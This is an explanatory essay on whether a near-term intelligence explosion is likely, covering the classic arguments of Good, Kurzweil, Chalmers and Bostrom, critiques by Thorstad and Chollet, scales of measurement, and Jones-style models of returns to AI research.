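# Arguments for and against a near-term intelligence explosion, and the measurement problems they depend on

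## What is an intelligence explosion, and who disagrees about it?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes so much to AI research that AI progress accelerates sharply. The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

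The loop in this argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. A weak version already exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research group Forethought, lists cases in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. So the dispute is about how strong the loop will get, and how soon. A near-term explosion is one that begins before about 2030. The essay also argues that the answer matters because faster AI research would probably speed up dangerous capabilities more than the work of making them safe, and would widen the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind.

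Many researchers take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53% of respondents to a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers thought one was at least 50% likely. The survey defined an explosion as a feedback loop that could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years, once AI did most research and development. This definition limits how long the speed-up would take but leaves open when it would start, so the result is weaker evidence for a near-term explosion than it looks.

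### Three things called the singularity

Writers often call this event "the singularity", but they also use the word for several other events. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collects nine meanings from the literature. Most discussion concerns three of them, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

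One idea is that technology accelerates steadily because inventions help people make further inventions. If progress follows a smooth curve, forecasters can use the curve to predict when future machines will arrive. The historian Henry Adams tried this in the 1900s, starting from the growth of coal extraction. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument. He says that each technology levels off but is replaced by one that improves faster, so overall progress remains exponential. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s.

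The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explains that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Good had already conceded something similar about machines designed by other machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The horizon idea does not require AI that improves itself, and Vinge's list of routes included biological enhancement of people and close links between people and computers. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that is nearly over. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

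Good's self-improvement loop is the sense that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear material going critical, where each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. In the loop, each improvement would set off more than one further improvement of similar size.

The mild forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms clash. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that a world with superhuman minds is predictable and that those minds won't change the trend. A long, smooth trend in computing power supports the first idea, but leaves open whether a feedback loop will later make the trend steeper.

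Mathematicians also use "singularity" to mean a point where a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think technological progress will become infinite, and complained that the shared word leads critics to dismiss the futurists' singularity as unphysical. A model that reaches infinity can still fit real events well for a while before it breaks down.

### Four shapes of growth

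The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows for four years in four different ways.

| Shape of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential: grows 100%, then 200%, 300%, 400% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

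Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while in super-exponential growth the rate keeps rising. Singular growth is the extreme case, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. The singular row follows a toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. In it, computers do the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and by year 4 infinitely many have happened.

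Singular growth can look slow at first. In year 2 the singular row is the lowest of the four, and in year 3 it only matches the linear row. One day before the end of year 4, it reaches about 1,460. Someone who saw only the first three years would have little reason to single it out, which is one reason early data do little to show which kind of growth is under way.

Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is 100% growth each time, but the second step is twice as big. Most accounts of an explosion require the percentage rate to rise as well.

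An intelligence explosion also requires growth to keep accelerating for long enough. Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted to the accelerating curve projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth fell below that curve in the 1970s, and by 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

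### Three kinds of scale

Every number in the growth table depends on being able to count units of whatever is growing. This is easy for money or computer chips, but it may be impossible for intelligence. The usual vocabulary for explaining why comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by what their numbers allow people to do.

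An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a hundredth of a second, and the runner-up may have beaten the next athlete by a minute, but the places don't show these gaps. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, as the Kelvin scale does at absolute zero. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the higher temperature is about 3.5% hotter.

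Different claims about AI progress require different measurement scales. An ordinal scale is enough to say that a new model is better than the old one. Saying that progress is steady or speeding up requires an interval scale. Describing progress in percentages or doublings, or calling it exponential, requires a ratio scale.

Whether growth is exponential or linear can depend on the scale used to measure it. The exponential row of the growth table (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) becomes linear if we record the number of doublings so far instead (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), though the order of the values stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives chess as a real example. It is correct to say both that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating system, and that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period.

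When a quantity grows singularly, it goes to infinity on a finite date, and the number of times it has doubled goes to infinity on the same date. A claim of singular growth therefore still holds when growth is measured in doublings, unlike a claim of exponential growth. It can fail on a scale with a maximum, however. For example, if the average time between a system's errors goes to infinity, its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

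Test scores, which supply much of the evidence on AI progress, are hard to classify in this scheme. A later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals. It lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval, but with a question mark.

### The main positions

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace the split more to differing views of history than to technical facts. That may be right about society, but the two categories are too broad for the debate about an intelligence explosion, because people who all expect AI to remake society still disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate. Parts of that narrower disagreement can be tested by measurement.

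The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue for explosive progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. If these trends last until AI research effort matches the human total, the combined effort will soon grow nearly as fast as AI effort alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

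Costs and computing power are ratio-scale quantities, so "25-fold" has a definite meaning for them. The weaker step is converting AI workers into an equivalent number of human researchers, because 25 times as many copies of a mediocre researcher may produce much less than 25 times the research. The timing is also less definite than "before 2030", since MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 of a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Hastings-Woodhouse reported the same month that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods, thought such systems could arrive in as little as five years.

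*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds a bounded speed-up quite plausible. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and progress accelerates. But some steps have a minimum duration, and once they reach it, growth settles at a much faster constant rate until it nears some ceiling. A bounded speed-up could still be harmful, since even a tenfold one would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds the related view that a slow ramp-up is more likely than a runaway, though his view concerns how the speed-up begins rather than where it stops.

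Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But Thorstad denies that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect growth to keep accelerating through a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change, however fast the models improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, saying that human beings are hard to speed up and that many institutions run on rigid schedules. But they conclude that decision-makers will fall dangerously behind the technology, rather than that its effects will be delayed. Neither conclusion settles how fast AI research itself will go.

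The most basic doubt is whether graphs of AI progress can show that it is speeding up. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many tests, rises in a shallow straight line. The time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI completes with a stated chance of success, curves upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. He does not deny that models are improving, since their order mostly stays the same whichever axis is used. But the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the axis, so the graphs are not good evidence that the gaps are growing. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly criticises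 people who plot test scores over time and then look for acceleration in the curve.

| Position | Claim | Who holds it | Trend it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion within years | AI research effort will soon dwarf human effort, and progress will accelerate sharply | MacAskill and Moorhouse, on a timescale of about a decade | Computing power, efficiency and the falling cost of running models |
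| Bounded speed-up | Progress accelerates, then settles at a faster but steady rate | *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, as a plausible course | The time that each round of improvement takes |
| Unjustified growth assumptions | Nobody has shown that acceleration would last | Thorstad | Falling output per unit of research effort |
| Slow spread | AI transforms society at the pace of human institutions | Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption of AI by firms and workers |
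| Faulty measures | The trends do not show how much more capable AI has become | Lewis | None; the same progress looks straight on one graph and curved on another |

A person can accept that AI is improving very quickly and still reject the claim that AI's own work will speed up that improvement enough to cause an intelligence explosion. For example, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures. Companies achieved most of that growth by buying more and better chips, and it would have happened without a self-improvement loop. A steep trend is therefore poor evidence for an explosion. Better evidence would be a trend that gets steeper because AI is doing the research, rather than because budgets are growing, on a scale where a change in steepness is meaningful.

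Even the arrival of superhuman AI would not prove that an intelligence explosion had happened. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. Observers barely notice the early gains because they are bad at distinguishing levels of subhuman ability. Progress then seems to leap when the machines cross the narrow range between an ordinary person and a genius.

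## What are the classic arguments for a singularity, and how well do they hold up?

Three arguments have done most to persuade people that a singularity, in the futurists' sense, is coming. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated a trend in the price of computing. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom both formalized Good's self-improvement loop, Chalmers as a series of premises and Bostrom as an equation. All three predate today's language models, so they rest more on general reasoning than on evidence about how such systems improve.

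### Kurzweil: cheaper computation

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made famous a chart of how much computation a fixed sum of money can buy. The amount has grown exponentially for about a century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. Kurzweil's argument has four steps:

1. Computation has been getting exponentially cheaper for a long time.
2. It will go on doing so, as each technology gives way to the next.
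3. Machines will match human intelligence once computers have the processing power of a brain and scientists understand the brain well enough to copy how it works.
4. After that, more computation will bring proportionately more intelligence.

By this route Kurzweil arrived at human-level AI by 2030, well before his date for the singularity.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, faulted Kurzweil's empirical case for a lack of scientific rigour. One worry is that anyone who draws a hundred-year curve in hindsight has to decide which machines belong on it and how to compare an adding machine with a microchip, and can easily make those choices in a way that smooths the curve. But hindsight can't explain the more recent part of the trend. In 1975 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double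 about every two years. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years.

Whether the trend will continue is less certain. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Another technology may take over, as Kurzweil expects, but earlier replacements do not guarantee the next one. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), the philosopher David Pearce finds the chart striking but warns that extrapolation has "a dismal track record" in futurology. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* lists Moore among those who dispute that a singularity is plausible.

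The inference from growth in computation to growth in intelligence is much weaker. If the two had risen in proportion, the computers of 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make that true, and why such an increase would give a machine extraordinary powers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also considered hardware a poor guide to progress in machine intelligence, because the main obstacle was finding the right software.

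The best reply is that hardware has mattered a great deal. Researchers have since found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. However, Thorstad notes that these are power laws, and that the leading versions show less than proportional gains. They support the claim that more computation makes better models, but not that doubling the computation doubles a model's intelligence.

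Chalmers's argument bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than Kurzweil's curve because it depends on machines designing machines, while the curve could continue with human engineers doing all the work.

### Chalmers: from AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

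1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build other intelligent systems. A war or a ban could stop them, as could a lack of motivation, which Chalmers thinks is the most likely obstacle. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, so the argument was not meant to show that an explosion is near.

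Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods are hard to extend. Chalmers gives the example of sexual reproduction, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning is easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

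*AGI Safety Literature Review* lists an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asks why the human level should be the threshold for self-improvement. Chalmers can answer that the human level has no special status, because his argument only needs a system that can build something better than itself. Humans are the clearest case of a system that might do this, but a machine that was less intelligent overall could in principle start the process.

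Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, each system is still more intelligent than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers himself raises this halving pattern and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind.

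There is little evidence against diminishing returns. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

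Chalmers partly answers this by pointing out that the proportionality thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. That lowers the burden of proof, but one example from the 1930s and 1940s still provides little evidence about whether 49 improvements in a row would come equally easily. Few people took up the question at first, and in a later reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

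The thesis also depends on a way to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing humans and animals, and give little guidance on how far one superhuman system is above another.

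### Can the argument do without intelligence?

Chalmers then tries to restate the argument without intelligence, using two abilities he calls G and H. A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is an ability that people care about, and enough G will produce any level of it. G might be programming skill, and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. If humans can build a system with more G than they have, G will grow explosively and H will increase with it, unless something intervenes.

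This answers the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as Thorstad, an opponent of the argument, agrees. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, he suggests replacing intelligence with a bundle of IQ tests and reasoning benchmarks. If machines were on course to go far beyond humans on all of them, there would still be reason for concern even if this wasn't really intelligence.

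But the new version still needs a ratio scale, because percentage differences in G have no meaning without one. In Chalmers's formal statement, if one system has 10% more G than another, the best system the first can create must have at least 10% more G than the best system the second can create. Suppose the programming skill of successive systems rises from 100 to 110 to 121. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The percentage gains now shrink, so G no longer counts as self-amplifying, even though the systems haven't changed.

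The link between G and H is less demanding. It requires only that a system with enough G have at least a given amount of H, so ranking systems is nearly enough. One could therefore state the whole argument more safely by naming a concrete achievement, such as running a year-long research project without help, and asking whether the loop would reach it, instead of claiming that abilities will multiply. Showing that each system can build a better one would not be enough, because in the halving example the improvements continue for ever but add up to very little.

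### Bostrom: effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concentrates on speed. He proposes that

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. The equation produces very different kinds of growth, depending on how the two quantities change:

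| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
| Proportional to the system's intelligence | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to the system's intelligence | Halves whenever intelligence doubles | Singular |

In Bostrom's worked example of singular growth, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

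Bostrom uses the history of computing to argue that recalcitrance could fall this fast. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while human effort stays roughly constant. Each doubling then adds twice as much capacity as the one before for about the same effort, so the effort needed per unit of capacity roughly halves.

Thorstad rejects both suppositions, arguing that capacity is not the same as intelligence and that effort did not stay constant. Economists have estimated in one study that the research effort needed to double transistor density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

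Whether recalcitrance rose or fell, however, depends on the unit of intelligence. With a doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Engineers were adding three million times as many transistors a year for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell nearly as fast as Bostrom supposed, and his equation still gives singular growth. If each doubling of transistors adds one unit of intelligence, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold, and the equation gives growth slower than exponential. Thorstad's point about rising effort therefore does little to weaken Bostrom's argument by itself, and the case against it depends mostly on the objection that transistors are not intelligence.

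That objection is hard for Bostrom to answer. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book's biggest problem is its failure to discuss what intelligence is. Without a unit of intelligence, recalcitrance has no definite value. The equation still helps organise the question by separating how much effort goes in from how hard the next improvement is, but we can't use it to predict which kind of growth to expect.

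Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three describe ordinary improvements. Programmers could simplify the first brain emulation, feed an AI a far larger body of knowledge such as the Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would be powerful and lasting enough to cause an explosion. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might pass a threshold where it is good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad thinks these two restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

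Some sympathetic readers were also unconvinced by the case for a fast takeoff. One participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* called it weak, arguing that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains, so Bostrom must be relying on a huge increase in optimization power. Later events partly support both sides. Training on enormous amounts of text did make AI much more capable, as Bostrom expected, but the gains came over years of rising spending rather than in one jump.

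### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad takes the definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology. Such a hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history. In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and it must keep growing until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

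Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing very fast growth is physically possible is not enough. This seems right for a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but predictions of less growth need less evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for instance, makes the much smaller claim that a bounded speed-up is plausible.

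Two further doubts are that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. AI systems doing research would face these problems too, since they come from the subject matter rather than from human weakness. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, existing estimates are too uncertain to show whether feedback loops would do so.

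Thorstad also appeals to physical limits such as energy, materials and the size of atoms. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but thinks it unlikely that the human brain is close to them. Physical limits are good evidence that growth will stop at some point, but weaker evidence that it will stop soon, unless someone can show that a particular limit will take effect before AI far surpasses people. The most relevant known limits are those on chips, which do not apply directly to improvements in software.

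Thorstad's fifth doubt is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

This evidence depends on how performance is measured. The gains in chess and Go are linear in Elo rating but exponential in odds of winning. Thorstad invites opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and odds of winning is one. It may be no better than Elo as a measure of intelligence, but the survey gives no reason to prefer Elo. Thorstad asks supporters of a singularity to say what scale they are using, and the claim of "linear gains in performance" needs the same explanation.

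### How much of the hypothesis survives?

Some philosophers have responded to Thorstad by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* presents a paper, co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought, that distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The paper argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments and faces weaker objections. It also uses a mathematical model to defend strong growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

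Thorstad objects to the word "weak". He says on *Into AI Safety* that until recently, everyone agreed the singularity meant accelerating growth to levels far beyond humanity. He argues that people who now predict growth without acceleration are making an entirely different claim and should defend it separately.

Thorstad's definition of a singularity fits the history well, since Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all had machines far beyond humans in mind. But refuting their claim does not refute the smaller claim of an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and then levelled off, that would be an intelligence explosion, though not a singularity by Thorstad's definition. Steady growth that AI research had not sped up would be neither.

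### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argues against the idea in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence is situational, so there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that a brain is part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also says that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, currently limit what they can do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. Chollet later proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

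If this is right, a machine with a better "brain" would soon be limited by its surroundings. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using tools.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the importance of brains. Chollet mocks the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their environment. MIRI answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chimpanzees that grow up among people have much the same surroundings as human children but don't become scientists, which suggests that surroundings, though clearly necessary, are not the only limit.

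The need for experiments and equipment probably limits AI more in some subjects than in others. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, while a mathematician needs little equipment, and AI systems have already produced new proofs that computers have checked. Research on AI software is in between, because it needs computing power for experiments but rarely a laboratory.

Chollet also argues from history that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. Yet its progress has been roughly linear despite growing resources. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects human intelligence to keep rising in the same way, alongside advances in civilisation and AI.

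Calling scientific progress linear requires a unit to measure it in, and there is no agreed way to judge whether discovering DNA's structure was a bigger step than quantum mechanics. Some countable measures of progress, such as transistors per chip, have grown exponentially. Chollet's observation is still a fair warning that a feedback loop need not produce an explosion.

Linear progress in the past is also compatible with a very large speed-up once AI supplies the research effort, if AI workers add to research as people do. Suppose, as Chollet's picture suggests, that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. If effort grows by 5% a year, it doubles about every 14 years. If it grew 25-fold a year, the rate at which MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of AI workers could grow, it would double more than four times a year. Progress would still be linear, but about 66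 times as fast for as long as that growth lasted.

### Which premises need a scale of intelligence?

Some of these premises are about things that people can observe or count. Others have no definite truth value until someone chooses a scale.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper (Kurzweil) | Empirical | A ratio scale, which prices and transistor counts provide |
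| More computation brings proportionately more intelligence (Kurzweil) | Depends on the scale | A ratio scale of intelligence |
| People will build AI that surpasses every human (Chalmers) | Empirical, for any stated set of tasks | An order |
| More capable systems can design proportionately more capable ones (Chalmers) | Depends on the scale | A ratio scale of design ability |
| Enough design ability brings other abilities with it (Chalmers) | Empirical | Little more than an order |
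| Improvement gets easier as intelligence rises (Bostrom) | Depends on the scale | A fixed unit of intelligence |
| Ideas get harder to find (Thorstad) | Empirical where people can count the results | A measure of effort and of output |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power (Thorstad) | Depends on the scale | A ratio scale of intelligence |
| Surroundings limit what a mind can achieve (Chollet) | Empirical | An order |
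| Science progresses linearly (Chollet) | Depends on the scale | An interval scale of scientific progress |

Recent modellers avoid part of the problem of measuring intelligence by assuming that AI can already do research as well as a person, and then modelling how efficiently it runs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Such a model may give a lower limit on what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

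Counting researchers also raises the question of whether copies of one AI contribute as much as the same number of different people. A critic of *Rebooting the singularity* argued in an online discussion that they do not, because human colleagues bring different ideas and training while copies are identical. Asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas does not make the ideas five times as good. A co-author of the paper replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate a talented researcher named Ava. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems, and each new person hired instead would likely be less able than Ava. The critic accepted that a few copies might help in proportion to their number, but expected a company entirely of Avas to be a "groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots.

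Experiments could test this argument, unlike the one over units of intelligence. A laboratory could give the same research problem to one copy of an AI, then to ten, then to a hundred, and measure how much each group improves the software's efficiency.

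## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

In the standard model, whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much extra copies of an AI add to research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain the growth of technology, and later researchers adapted it to research done by AI.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

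Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where ^ means "to the power of". A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

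So with a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows whenever β is above 0. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because the population grew exponentially too.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI can already do research as well as a person, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software. If C is the amount of compute, the number of AI researchers is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

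dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

When research effort has been growing steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. That makes it possible to estimate r from history, and Forethought judged in 2025 that it was probably above 1 for AI software. (Some papers use the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

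The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold gain takes | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4 weeks | 28 months | Infinite after about 32 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months | Infinite after about 7.5 years |
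| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 7 years | Keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |

The dates at which growth becomes infinite come from adding up the doubling times. In the second row, these are 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on. Each is the same fraction of the one before, so the infinite series adds up to only about 90 months.

A loop that fades can still change a great deal. In the last row, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in seven years, compared with five years if efficiency kept doubling every six months. If the first doubling took a year instead of six months, every date in the table would be twice as far away.

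### What makes the loop weaker or stronger

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not follow. Even if AI did all the research, as in the table's last row, growth would still slow if finding new ideas became harder quickly enough.

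The equation L = C × A also assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, which doesn't assume this, growth accelerates if r multiplied by the strength of this link is above 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.8% to research effort, the product in the r = 1.2 case is 0.96, and the loop fades.

There is good reason to doubt that the link is one-for-one. Efficiency is often measured by the resources needed to train a model to a given standard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. But matching an old model with 700 times less training time doesn't necessarily make 700 times as many good researchers available.

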